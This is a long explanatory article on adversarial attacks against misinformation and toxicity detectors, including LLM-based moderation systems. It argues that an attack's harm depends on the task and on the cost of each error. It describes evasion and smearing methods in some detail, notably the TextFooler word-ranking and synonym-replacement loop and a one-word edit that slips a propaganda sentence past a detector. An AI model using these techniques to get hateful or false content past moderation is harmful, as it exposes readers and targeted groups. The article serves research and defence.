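# Adversarial Attacks on Misinformation and Toxicity Detectors, and How Their Harm Depends on the Task

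## Text classifiers, harmful-content detectors and adversarial examples

An adversarial attack on a harmful-content detector is a deliberate change to a text that makes the detector mislabel it, although people understand it much as they would the original. Social media companies, publishers and researchers use such detectors to find insults, hate speech, propaganda and false claims in more text than human staff could read. An attack can either get harmful text past the detector (evasion) or get harmless or true text flagged as harmful or false (smearing). In a related kind of attack, the attacker tries to make a text generator, such as a translator, summariser or chatbot, produce harmful output.

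### From a text to a score and a label

A detector is usually a classifier, a model that assigns a text one of a fixed set of labels, or a larger system built around one. Most classifiers compute a score and compare it with a threshold. Suppose a restaurant wants to separate complaints from its other online reviews, and trains a very simple classifier on old reviews that its staff have sorted. Training gives each word a weight, say 2.5 for "dreadful", 0.5 for "cold" and zero for the rest, and every review starts from −1. The sum for "The soup was dreadful and cold" is then −1 + 2.5 + 0.5 = 2. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts any sum z into a score between 0 and 1, which is 0.88 for this review. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier labels the review a complaint.

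BERT, which Google released in 2018, and related language models such as RoBERTa replace the table of word weights with a hundred million or more learned numbers. They split a text into words and pieces of words, represent each one as a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding text, and compute the score from those lists. Developers train such a model on a large body of general text, then fine-tune it by training it further on examples that people have labelled for the task. As before, the classifier assigns a label by comparing the score with a threshold.

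Some services return scores without applying a threshold. Perspective API, a free tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, returns separate scores for toxicity, insults, threats, profanity and several other attributes and lets publishers decide how to use them, as Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* explains. Users therefore choose their own thresholds. In *Policy Over Purpose*, an audit of moderation systems, Chance and Chang (2026) set the threshold at 0.7 for Perspective's identity-attack score and at 0.5 for ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google.

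A false negative is a harmful text that the detector passes, and a false positive is a harmless text that it flags. Raising the detector's threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. For example, a comment that scores 0.6 is flagged at a threshold of 0.5 but passes at 0.7. Because the scores of harmful and harmless texts overlap in practice, no threshold eliminates both errors, and which error is worse depends on the task.

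The meaning of an error rate also depends on what it is a share of. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, began to publish worldwide figures on its mistakes in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reports that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that users produced in the third quarter of 2025, and that a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives later that year. Because 0.1% of 100 billion is 100 million, the number of wrongful removals could still be large. The figure is also a share of all content, not of the content that Meta removed. Rule-breaking content is rare (Meta put the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.15% to 0.16%), so wrongful removals could be a tiny share of all content but a considerable share of removals.

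### What the detectors decide

Six detection tasks recur in research on these attacks.

- A toxicity detector decides whether a comment is so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it is, in Perspective's definition, "likely to make someone leave a discussion".
- A hate speech detector decides whether a text attacks or demeans people because of a characteristic such as race, religion or sexual orientation. A crude insult without such a basis is toxic but is not hate speech, and a politely worded text can be hate speech.
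- A hyperpartisan news detector decides whether an article takes one political side so completely that it no longer resembles ordinary reporting. The article need not contain a false statement.
- A propaganda detector decides whether a sentence or passage uses a manipulative technique of persuasion, such as loaded language, an appeal to fear or a false choice between two options.
- A rumour detector decides whether a circulating post, often taken together with the replies to it, spreads an unverified story. Some datasets use a narrower label and count only stories that turned out to be false.
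- A fact-checking system compares a claim with evidence, for instance passages from an encyclopedia, and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or leaves the matter open.

The name of a task does not determine the correct label. Chance and Chang compare several vendors' definitions of hate. Llama Guard 3, a moderation model from Meta, covers text that "demeans or dehumanizes people on the basis of their sensitive, personal characteristics". OpenAI's moderation service covers content that "expresses, incites, or promotes hate" on grounds such as race or caste, and ShieldGemma's policy explicitly names racial slurs. A slur that members of the insulted group have reclaimed and use affectionately among themselves falls outside Llama Guard 3's definition, read faithfully, but may fall within ShieldGemma's. Chance and Chang audited systems on 300 posts, each containing one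 of three slurs and labelled by at least five people from the community concerned. None of the systems agreed reliably with those people. To show that an attack has fooled a detector, researchers must therefore first specify whose labels count as correct.

### The moderation pipeline and the arrival of language models

On a large platform, the classifier is one stage among several. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle of collecting labelled examples, automatic detection, human review and user appeals, and audits whose findings feed back into the system. Small, fast models screen every post, since running a large language model (LLM) on all of them is often too slow and expensive. LLMs handle ambiguous posts, such as those with sarcasm, cultural allusions or harassment that contains no obvious insult. Flagged posts go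 to human reviewers, and an LLM may summarise a long thread for them or draft the explanation to the user.

An operator might remove every post that scores above 0.95, send those between 0.6 and 0.95 to a reviewer, and publish the rest. The safeguards then differ for the two kinds of attack. A harmful post that evades the detector is published, and no reviewer sees it unless a user reports it. A harmless post that an attacker has made look harmful to the detector may be reviewed before it is removed, and its writer can appeal afterwards.

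In March 2026, Meta announced in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (2026) that more advanced AI systems would take over much of its enforcement work and that it would rely less on outside vendors. People keep the final say on appeals against disabled accounts and on reports to law enforcement, according to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that LLMs had replaced half of all requests for human review by the middle of the year. For some types of content, Meta was aiming to have them take over 90% of tasks by the end of 2026.

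Meta employees told the Guardian in November that the systems handle nuance badly, especially outside English, and that users find wrongful removals harder to reverse than before. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports these complaints and Meta's reply that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true, because the systems could perform well on average but poorly in smaller languages.

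An LLM can also do the classifier's job itself. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) sets out the usual form. The operator joins an instruction, a written policy P and the content C into one prompt q, and the model's probability of the answer "violation" serves as the score:

p = P(y = 1 | q), where y = 1 means that C violates P.

ShieldGemma computes its score from the probabilities the model gives to "Yes" and "No" as the next word. Other systems return less information. Llama Guard 3 returns a flag and one of 14 hazard categories, and WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, returns only yes-or-no answers. The prompt can include more than the post, such as the account's name, follower count and recent posts. In that case, someone who rewords the post changes only part of the model's input.

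An operator can change an LLM detector's rules by rewriting its policy, without training a new model, but the label then depends on the wording of both the prompt and the post. Kath and colleagues cite work by Jaremko (2025) in which the same model rated an implicitly abusive sentence as harmful under one prompt template and neutral under another. For an LLM detector, the victim model (the model that an attack tries to mislead) is therefore a combination of model, policy text and threshold, and an attack that works on one combination may fail on another.

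Much of the published evidence still concerns the older generation. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) traces 241 research papers that involve Perspective. Of these, 140 used it to measure or filter toxicity in other material, 83 evaluated it, and 18 critiqued it. Jigsaw will close the service on December 31, 2026, and will not directly help publishers move to a successor, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

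### Adversarial examples

Write f for the classifier, x for a text and y for its true label. An altered text x′ is an adversarial example if three things hold:

f(x) = y,  f(x′) ≠ y,  and the true label of x′ is still y.

The restaurant's classifier is easy to fool in this sense. An attacker could change the review to "The soup was woeful and cold". If "woeful" never occurred in the training reviews, it has no weight, so the sum drops to −0.5 and the score to 0.38. The classifier then labels the review "not a complaint", though any reader would still recognize it as one.

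The first condition excludes texts that the classifier already gets wrong. *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a guide to TextAttack, an open-source library for such experiments, explains that the software skips these texts because there is nothing left to attack. The third condition, label preservation, excludes edits that change the correct label. If the new review had read "The soup was delightful and cold", the classifier would have been right to change its answer, because the diner would be praising a chilled soup.

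For a detector with score s and threshold τ, evasion changes a harmful text x with s(x) ≥ τ into a text x′ that is still harmful but has s(x′) < τ. Smearing changes a harmless text that scores below τ into one that is still harmless but scores τ or higher. In both cases the attacker only has to move the score across the threshold, so if τ is 0.5, a harmful text that scores 0.55 is generally easier to get past the detector than one that scores 0.95.

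Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) observe in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* that researchers mostly preserve labels by preserving meaning. This is sensible for a fact-checking system, because two sentences that make the same claim are either both true or both false. It is less reliable when the label depends on how something is said. A polite paraphrase of a rude comment may keep the criticism but lose the toxicity, in which case the detector is right to classify it as non-toxic.

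The idea of adversarial examples came to text from image recognition. In TextAttack's example, a classifier correctly recognises a photograph of a pig, but labels it an airliner with high confidence after someone adds a faint layer of carefully chosen noise. The two pictures look identical. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers, and an attacker can change every one of them by an amount too small to see while the effects on the score add up. Text can't be changed by such small amounts. The smallest possible edit is normally to a single character, which a reader can notice. A partial exception is that computers store characters as numeric codes, and some characters with different codes look alike on a screen, so two texts can look the same to a reader even though their codes differ. Software can often undo these substitutions before the text reaches the classifier.

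Researchers have had to settle for changes that keep the text similar, rather than changes that are invisible. TextAttack distinguishes two kinds of similarity. Under visual similarity, x′ looks almost like x, perhaps with a typing error or two. Readers cope well with misspellings, but a misspelt word may be new to the model. A spellchecker is a fairly effective remedy. Under semantic similarity, x′ must mean the same as x but may look different, as when "woeful" replaces "dreadful". A spellchecker does not catch such substitutions, but the attacker needs a list of synonyms or a second model to check that the meaning is unchanged. Paraphrases of whole sentences were still rare in attack research when Li and colleagues wrote in 2023, because good ones were hard to generate automatically.

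### What the attacker wants and what the attacker can see

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, f(x′) ≠ y, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs a particular label y* that the attacker chose in advance, f(x′) = y*. With two labels the distinction disappears, because a harmful text that isn't labeled harmful must be labeled harmless. The distinction matters for a fact-checking system with three verdicts. Someone who spreads a false claim wants the verdict "supported", so an untargeted attack that changes the verdict from "refuted" to "not enough evidence" is less useful to them. The difference between causing some wrong output and causing one chosen output is much larger for text generators, which can produce countless outputs.

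Attackers also differ in what they know about the victim model. In the scheme of Li and colleagues, a white-box attacker has access to the model's inner workings and can compute gradients, which measure how much the score changes in response to a small change in each part of the input. In the restaurant example, this attacker could read off the weight of 2.5 on "dreadful". A grey-box attacker sees only the output scores, but can still find out which word to replace by deleting words and comparing the results. Deleting "cold" from the review lowers the score from 0.88 to 0.82, while deleting "dreadful" lowers it to 0.38. A black-box attacker sees only the final label and would see no effect from deleting "cold", because the review is still labelled a complaint.

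Many papers use "black-box" for any attacker who cannot look inside the model, including one who sees its scores. Grey-box and black-box attackers learn by submitting texts, so experiments normally fix a query budget, the number of times the attacker may submit a text and see the result. An attacker with no access at all can still prepare a text against a different model and hope that it transfers to the real one. Social network users are often close to that position. They may see only that a post disappeared some hours later, without learning whether a classifier, a reviewer or another user's complaint caused it.

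## Why the harm of an attack depends on the task and the label

An attack on a film-review classifier and an attack on a hate speech detector may use the same software and succeed equally often, but only the second lets hateful posts reach readers. Li and colleagues note briefly in their survey that the harm of an attack depends on the task or the labels. Their examples of harmful attacks are texts altered to evade misinformation or toxicity detectors. They do not explain why these attacks are worse than others, or how much worse they are.

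An attack's success rate does not measure its harm. In *TCAB*, Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) ran twelve attack methods against classifiers trained on six datasets, three of abusive comments and three of opinions about films or climate change. TextFooler, a word-replacement method, fooled the classifiers on 94% of the short film reviews in one dataset, 82% of the toxic Wikipedia comments and 83% of the abusive texts in a dataset called Hatebase. A ranking by success rate would make the attack on film reviews look like the most serious of the three.

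### The cost matrix

A cost matrix lists the harm of each possible error. Its entry C(y, ŷ) is the harm done when the classifier assigns the label ŷ to a text whose true label is y. A correct answer does no harm, so C(y, y) = 0. The numbers below are invented and describe a fact-checking system with three verdicts.

| Correct verdict | System answers "supported" | System answers "refuted" | System answers "not enough evidence" |
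|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Refuted | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Not enough evidence | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Labeling a false claim "supported" has a harm of 10 here, because readers may trust the claim more than they would have without the system. Labeling it "not enough evidence" has a harm of only 3, because the system has failed to warn readers but hasn't endorsed the claim. A targeted attack that changes "refuted" to "supported" is therefore over three times as harmful as an attack that only changes it to "not enough evidence". The 8 in the first row is the harm of labeling a true claim "refuted". The units are arbitrary, and only the ratios between the entries matter.

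A film-review classifier has a matrix of the same form, but every entry is close to zero if the website uses the labels only to display a percentage of favourable reviews. An attack makes the errors in one cell more frequent without changing the matrix entries, so the harm it does is the number of extra errors multiplied by the harm per error in that cell.

### A simple estimate

For a hate speech detector, the cost of missing a post depends on how many people read the post and on what reading it costs each of them. The harm of an evasion campaign is then roughly

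harm = N × s × k × r × c

where

- N is the number of attempts, meaning hateful posts that the attacker alters and submits;
- s is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that pass the detector;
- k is the share of successes that keep their hateful meaning;
- r is the average number of people a published post reaches;
- c is the average cost per person reached.

Take an illustrative campaign of 1,000 hateful posts, all of which the detector would have removed in their original wording. Suppose that 40% pass, that 80% of those keep their meaning, and that each published post has 200 readers. Then 400 posts pass, 320 of them are still hateful, and the campaign produces 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 200 = 64,000 exposures. (That is fewer than 64,000 people if some of them see several of the posts.)

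The 80% figure is realistic. Asthana and colleagues had five people rate each of 5,581 altered texts, and about 81% of the altered abusive comments still counted as toxic by the median rating. The 40% figure is within the range they measured on Hatebase, where the twelve methods succeeded on between 13% and 83% of texts. It may be too high for an ordinary user, though, because their software could query the classifier up to 500 times per text, and few social network users could do that unnoticed.

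At the same 40% rate, the classifier counts 400 of 1,000 negative film reviews as positive. In the ratings that Asthana and colleagues collected, only about half of the altered film reviews kept their original sentiment, which leaves 200 real errors. On a website with 10,000 reviews, 200 errors raise the share of favourable reviews from, say, 60% to 62%. Anyone who opens one of the 200 reviews still reads that the film is bad, so the harm per reader is close to zero, and so is the total harm.

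Finally, suppose someone alters 1,000 harmless posts to make the detector flag them, and the posts remain harmless. At a 40% success rate, the detector wrongly flags 400 posts. No reader sees anything hateful, so counting exposures doesn't measure this harm. The attack harms up to 400 writers, who may lose a post or an account, and the people who would have read the posts. If the platform removes all 400 posts and each would have had 200 readers, the attack prevents 80,000 readings.

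### Motive, consequences and other safeguards

The three examples all have 1,000 attempts, but real attackers have very different reasons to make them. Someone who wants a film to look popular can write a favourable review, and gains little from one that people read as negative and a classifier counts as positive. Someone who wants to spread hatred has no such alternative, because the message has to reach readers intact. Motive also affects which weaknesses matter. Researchers often dismiss attacks that produce unnatural text, because such text is rare in practice. Li and colleagues argue that a model must withstand even rare and unnatural text if its mistakes could be devastating, if it runs in circumstances nobody can foresee, or if attackers are malicious enough to look for rare cases. They place fact verification, anti-social content and fake news in the last group.

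The harm also depends on what the platform does with a flagged post. Suppose that an unflagged post gets 200 readers and that ranking it lower cuts this to 50. Suppose also that a post under human review stays visible until 20 people have read it, and that reviewers decide wrongly one time in ten. The table compares the two campaigns under three policies. For evasion, it counts only the readings that the attack adds, because a hateful post that the platform ranks lower still gets 50 readers.

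| What follows a flag | Extra readings of hateful posts (320 evade) | Lost readings of harmless posts (400 wrongly flagged) |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | 64,000 | 80,000 |
| Lower ranking | 48,000 | 60,000 |
| Human review, then removal if the reviewer agrees | 51,840 | 7,200 |

Compared with automatic removal, human review eliminates 91% of the harm from smearing but only 19% of the harm from evasion, because reviewers see only flagged posts. Operators who worry mostly about evasion need a safeguard that does not depend on the detector's flag.

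User reports are one such safeguard. If they get each hateful post removed after 50 readers, the 64,000 exposures fall to 16,000. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, note that user reports might allow a platform to get by with a weak classifier. But reports help less when the audience wants the content. In the paper's example, viewers of an illegal stream of a boxing match tolerate obvious distortions of the picture because they want to see the match, and they have no reason to report it. A group that welcomes hateful posts would likewise tolerate strange spelling and not report them.

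Gilmer and colleagues point out that a social media site might ban an attacker after the first prohibited upload, which leaves little opportunity to experiment. In the illustrative campaign, 600 of the 1,000 attempts fail, so if each failure leads to a ban, the attacker loses 600 accounts while publishing 320 hateful posts. At a success rate of 90%, the attacker would lose only 100 accounts and publish 720 hateful posts. A small improvement in the detector can therefore deter attackers even if many posts still pass, provided that new accounts are hard to obtain.

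### Matching research to real attackers

Gilmer and colleagues wrote their paper because they thought most work on defences had neglected such questions. They counted well over fifty papers, mainly about images, that made nearly the same assumptions about the attack. In these papers, the attacker receives a randomly chosen example that the classifier gets right and may change it only by a small numerical amount. The papers often justified this limit on the grounds that people should not notice the change. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need an unnoticeable change, and found no convincing case.

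They sort attackers instead by what an altered input has to achieve. Some attackers must preserve the content of one particular item, such as a specific false claim they want to spread. Others may submit anything that carries a certain kind of content. These include spammers and the "content troll", who wants to get any objectionable material onto a social media service. A third group only has to avoid looking suspicious to people nearby, and a fourth faces no constraint on the input. The hateful campaign above could fit either of the first two descriptions. An attacker who wants one particular message to appear has to keep altering it, while a troll can drop any post that proves difficult and try another.

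A troll may not even need to alter anything. If a detector misses 10% of ordinary hateful posts, 1,000 unedited posts put 100 in front of readers, with their meaning fully intact. At 200 readers each, that is 20,000 exposures without any adversarial example. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack, and it counts against defences that reduce ordinary accuracy. Suppose a defence cuts the share of altered posts that pass from 40% to 20%, but raises the share of ordinary hateful posts that pass from 10% to 15%. Let q be the share of hateful posts that attackers have altered. The defence reduces the total only if

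q × 0.20 > (1 − q) × 0.05,

that is, if q is more than one in five. One of the paper's authors, Ian Goodfellow, makes the same kind of comparison for a defended image classifier, which is preferable to an undefended one only if attackers of the assumed kind are present at least 7.1% of the time. Both errors in the text example fall in the same cell of the cost matrix, so their costs cancel. If the defence instead flagged more harmless posts, the comparison would also need the ratio between the two costs.

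Gilmer and colleagues also ask whether an attacker would prefer a cruder method. Researchers had often imagined attackers putting subtle marks on a stop sign to confuse self-driving cars, but knocking the sign over is easier, requires no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Gilmer and colleagues describe their scenarios as sketches, and they did not measure how often real attackers use these methods. Their test is still useful for hate speech and false claims, which pass it because the attacker needs people to read the text, so the text itself has to get past the detector.

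### From spam filters to one-sided guarantees

The idea that errors have unequal costs is older than research on neural networks' adversarial examples. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled spam filtering as a game in which the filter and the spammer each have their own payoffs. The filter gained 1 for each correct decision and lost 1 for each spam message it let through. It lost 10, 100 or 1,000, depending on the experiment, for each legitimate message it blocked. A filter that maximises its expected payoff should block a message only if

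P(spam) / P(legitimate) > (1 + 10) / (1 + 1) = 5.5

when the penalty is 10. It therefore has to be about 85% sure that a message is spam. At a penalty of 1,000, it has to be 99.8% sure.

The spammer in this game looks for the set of edits that gets a message past the filter with the smallest total penalty, and makes them only if that penalty is less than the value of delivering the message. In the experiments, delivery was worth 20 and each added or replaced word carried a penalty of 1. The game formalizes motive, because the spammer leaves the message alone if the penalty would exceed the value of delivery, even though an adversarial example exists.

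Dalvi and colleagues tested the model on a linguistics mailing list with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. At the penalty of 10, an ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages. Once the spammer could add words, it missed all 481. The researchers then built a filter that worked out which spam messages a spammer would have turned into each incoming text, and added their probabilities to its estimate that the message was spam. This filter missed 93. When the spammer instead replaced words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 messages and the new one missed 164. These results are optimistic because they assume that the filter knows the spammer's costs and that the spammer expects an ordinary filter. When the researchers let both sides keep adapting with the added-words attack, they never reached a stable outcome.

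Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, brought the cost matrix to neural networks and to guarantees. Earlier work had trained image classifiers so that a mathematical proof could rule out any change of label when each pixel changed by no more than a set amount. Zhang and Evans demanded this proof only for the changes of label that matter. Their measure is

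robust cost = (1/n) × Σᵢ Σⱼ C(yᵢ, j) × uᵢⱼ,

where n is the number of images whose class has at least one costly error, and uᵢⱼ is 1 if the proof fails to rule out that an attacker could turn image i into class j, and 0 if it succeeds. Training minimises the ordinary error plus a penalty that weights each unproven case by its entry in C.

When only misreading a handwritten 4 as a 9 counted as harmful, the standard robust classifier lacked a guarantee against that error for 10.08% of the 4s, compared with 1.02% for the cost-sensitive classifier. The cost-sensitive classifier also had a lower error rate on unaltered digits, 3.00% against 3.39%. The benefit was smaller when more kinds of error counted as harmful. When every misreading of an odd digit did, the share without a guarantee fell only from 14.45% to 9.97%. A classifier that does not have to resist harmless errors can, in effect, use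 more of its capacity to resist harmful ones.

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, extended such guarantees to larger networks and medical images. Their method classifies many copies of an image, each with random noise of standard deviation σ, and returns the most frequent answer. If that answer is correct, no change to the image smaller than the following radius can cause a costly error:

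(σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)].

Here p is the probability of the correct answer on a noisy copy, q is the probability of the most likely harmful error, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.60, a harmless error 0.35 and a harmful error 0.05. Protection against both errors reaches a radius of 0.32σ, while protection against the harmful one alone reaches 0.95σ. A detector with two labels cannot benefit this way, because each text has only one possible wrong label. A fact-checking system with three verdicts could benefit if someone found a way to apply the method to text.

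For two labels, Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, designed a guarantee that covers one class only. Let g(x) be the classifier's score minus its threshold, so that it flags x when g(x) is positive. They build g from a convex function, one whose graph curves upwards like a bowl and so never lies below its tangents. In the simplest version, for any change δ to the input,

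g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) + ∇g(x)·δ ≥ g(x) − ‖∇g(x)‖ × ‖δ‖,

where ∇g(x) is the gradient and the double bars denote length. The right-hand side stays positive as long as ‖δ‖ is less than g(x)/‖∇g(x)‖, so every smaller change leaves the input flagged. Take g(x) = x² − 1 with a single number as input. At x = 3 the score is 8 and the slope is 6, which guarantees a radius of 8/6, or about 1.33. The flag in fact disappears only at x = 1, a distance of 2, so the guarantee is correct but cautious.

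The tangent gives no such protection to unflagged inputs, because a convex function can rise much faster than its tangent. A small change may therefore be enough to get a harmless input flagged. Lowering the threshold enlarges the guaranteed radius but also flags more inputs, and a detector that flags everything has an infinite radius but is useless.

None of these three guarantees has been shown to work for text. Pfrommer and colleagues tested theirs on images and malware files, but they concede that the malware result is mainly illustrative, because a small edit such as reordering unrelated instructions can greatly change a file's numerical representation. Paraphrasing a sentence can also greatly change its numerical representation.

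The one-sided guarantee also assumes that attackers only want to make harmful content look harmless. Pfrommer and colleagues say that a spammer will try to make spam look legitimate and "never conversely", and they extend this logic to hate speech and fake news. Dalvi and colleagues build the same assumption into their game, where the attacker cannot alter innocent messages at all. Asthana and colleagues likewise attacked only toxic comments, but they note that someone might trick another user into posting text that triggers the abuse filter, to get that user banned. They expect this to be much less common than evasion. Even if they are right, a wrongful ban can do serious harm to the person banned. A zero in Xin and colleagues' matrix means that there is no significant incentive to attack, whereas a zero in Zhang and Evans's matrix means that the operator does not care about the error. The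 attacker's gain and the victim's loss therefore need separate tables, as Dalvi and colleagues had for their two players.

### Disputed cases and disputed costs

Attacks on sentiment classifiers can be harmful. An investment fund might use software that buys a company's shares whenever a classifier labels news about the company as positive. After a bad quarter, a false report would be fraud, so the company would have a reason to write a truthful one that people read as bad news but the classifier labels as positive. One such adversarial example could cost the fund a large sum. A hotel whose position on a booking site depends on the sentiment of its reviews would have a similar incentive.

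In the closest experiment to this case, Zhang and Evans imagined a forger who profits when a machine reads a digit on a cheque as a larger one, and set the cost of each such error to the square of the difference between the digits. Reading a 1 as a 7 costs 36, reading a 1 as a 2 costs 1, and reading a 7 as a 1 costs nothing. Cost-sensitive training lowered the robust cost from 2.245 to 0.947. Gilmer and colleagues had already questioned the scenario, arguing that forgers manage without fooling any classifier, and that a bank teller who compares the image of the cheque with the transaction will reverse the payment sooner if the two do not match. Their point about the teller applies to the investment fund only if someone reads the news before the trade becomes irreversible. These cases fit the claim of Li and colleagues if "task" includes what people do with the output, since the name of the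 task alone is a poor guide to harm.

A second objection is that researchers still learn how models fail from attacks on harmless tasks. Catherine Olsson, writing as catherio (2019) in *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models*, describes adversarial examples as a proof of concept that a system is unsafe if its safety depends on a classifier never making obvious mistakes. Nicholas Carlini's talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* discusses an attack that makes a classifier label a picture of a cat as guacamole. He says the attack is no real threat but points to something fundamental about how all machine learning models behave. In a footnote to the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow similarly defends research on small changes to images as basic research that may matter for security later.

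Researchers have good reason to study film reviews, which are plentiful, inoffensive and easy to label, but that does not make a successful attack on them harmful. A weakness found in a film-review classifier becomes a security problem when the same method also works on a detector that someone has a motive to evade, and researchers have to test that separately. In ratings collected by Asthana and colleagues, the altered texts kept their label far more often for abuse than for sentiment, so a researcher who had studied only film reviews would have underestimated how often evasion leaves a comment toxic.

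The hardest objection to answer is that people disagree about what counts as harm. They disagree about whether a post is hateful, as the audit by Chance and Chang showed for reclaimed slurs, and a claim that lacks evidence today may turn out to be true. If one group of readers considers 80% of the successful posts hateful and another only 50%, the campaign produces 64,000 exposures to hateful posts by the first group's standard and 40,000 by the second's. The groups may also differ on how much harm each exposure does, which is likely to be greater for members of the insulted group than for other readers.

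Such disagreements can change which attack is worse. With automatic removal, the evasion campaign produces 64,000 exposures and the smearing campaign produces 400 wrongful removals. The two do equal harm if one wrongful removal is as bad as 160 exposures. Someone who thinks a wrongful removal is worse than that should consider smearing the more harmful attack. By the second group's standard, the break-even point is only 100 exposures.

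Researchers can check whether a conclusion depends on these values, even though they cannot settle them. Dalvi and colleagues ran their experiments with three penalties for blocking a legitimate message. As the penalty rose from 10 to 100 to 1,000, the filter that accounted for added words missed 93, 123 and 164 spam messages, while the ordinary filter missed all 481 each time. The same filter was therefore better whether blocking a legitimate message was considered ten times or a thousand times as bad as missing a piece of spam.

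## How an attack searches for a text the classifier gets wrong

Attack software tries altered versions of a text until the classifier's answer changes. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, the paper that accompanies the library, describe any such attack as a combination of four parts:

- a goal, which defines success, such as any wrong label or one chosen label;
- the permitted changes, such as swapping two letters or replacing a word with a synonym;
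- constraints, which rule out versions that stray too far from the original in meaning or grammar;
- a search method, which decides what versions to try and in what order.

*Searching for a Search Method* (2020) calls the set of all altered texts that the permitted changes and constraints allow the search space. This set is usually far too large to test in full. If each word of a 20-word sentence has five acceptable synonyms, there are 6²⁰ versions, or about 3.7 quadrillion. The search method has to find a successful one in a few hundred attempts.

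### Rank, replace, check

The most common search method changes one word at a time and starts with the words that matter most to the classifier. Half of the 16 attacks that Morris and colleagues catalogued do this. To find these words, the program removes each word wᵢ in turn and measures how far the score of the correct label y falls:

Iᵢ = P(y | x) − P(y | x without wᵢ).

In the restaurant example, this gives "dreadful" an importance of 0.50 and "cold" 0.06. The ranking takes one query per word.

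Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, set out the rest of the loop for TextFooler:

1. Take the most important word not yet tried and list the words closest to it in meaning.
2. Discard candidates that are a different part of speech, or that change the meaning of the whole sentence too much according to a separate model.
3. Submit the text with each remaining candidate. If any of them changes the label, keep the one that stays closest to the original meaning, and stop.
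4. Otherwise, keep the candidate that lowers the score most, and return to step 1 with the next word.

Much of TextFooler's effect comes from how it ranks words. The attack reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy on short film reviews from 86% to 11.5%. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but chose them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

The check on meaning, by contrast, makes the attack harder. Without it, the classifier's accuracy on the film reviews fell to 6.2% and the average number of queries fell from 166 to 131. But some replacements made no sense, such as "diction" for "expressive" in one review.

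### One word in a propaganda sentence

*Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) describes a successful attack on a propaganda detector, a small neural network. The original sentence claims that, despite "the hysteria of the left", the Trump administration has obviously been firm with Russia. The detector correctly labelled it propaganda, with a score of 94.76%. A word-replacement attack called BERT-ATTACK then tried 26 altered versions. The last one changed only the first word, from "Despite" to "Given". This lowered the propaganda score to 45.35%, below the 50% threshold, so the detector labelled the sentence "no propaganda".

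The sentence has 23 words, so ranking them probably used most of the 26 attempts. The final score is close to the threshold because the search stops as soon as the label changes. With a threshold of 40%, the detector would still have flagged the new version, but the attack could then have replaced a second word.

The replacement lowered the sentence's z, the sum that the logistic function turns into a score, from 2.9 to −0.2. Changing one preposition therefore lowered z by 3.1, which is more than the weight of 2.5 that the restaurant's classifier puts on "dreadful". The new word slightly alters the logic, since the hysteria is now a reason for the conclusion instead of an obstacle to it, but the sentence is still propaganda because it keeps the loaded phrase. However, the detector was an easy target. Its F-score, which combines the share of propaganda it finds with the share of its flags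 that are correct, was only 0.49 out of 1.

### Why a small change can be enough

A classifier learns whatever predicts the label in its training data, including cues that have nothing to do with what the label means. In their survey, Li and colleagues call these biased features. For example, in some datasets of sentence pairs, a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first or contradicts it. The people who wrote the contradictions often negated the first sentence, so models learned to treat "no" and "never" as signs of contradiction.

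Something similar may have happened with "Despite", though nobody has checked. About 29% of the sentences in the propaganda dataset contain propaganda. Suppose, for illustration, that the figure is 75% among sentences with "despite", because the word is common in opinionated writing. The odds of propaganda are then 3 to 1 for these sentences, compared with 0.42 to 1 overall. A simple classifier that counts words would give "despite" a weight of ln(3/0.42), or about 2. The word would be good evidence of propaganda on average, but a writer can replace it and keep the manipulative part of the sentence.

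Classifiers also depend on a few words when the text is long. In *BERT-ATTACK*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) reduced a classifier's accuracy on film reviews averaging 215 words from 90.9% to 11.4% by replacing 4.4% of the words, or about nine per review. They conclude that the classifier, unlike people, tends to judge a long review by a handful of words.

The most influential word in a toxic comment is often the insult itself rather than an incidental cue, and replacing it with something milder may make the comment harmless. The score falls whether the replaced word is an insult or an incidental cue, so the search loop treats both replacements the same way.

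### What the attacker loses without gradients or scores

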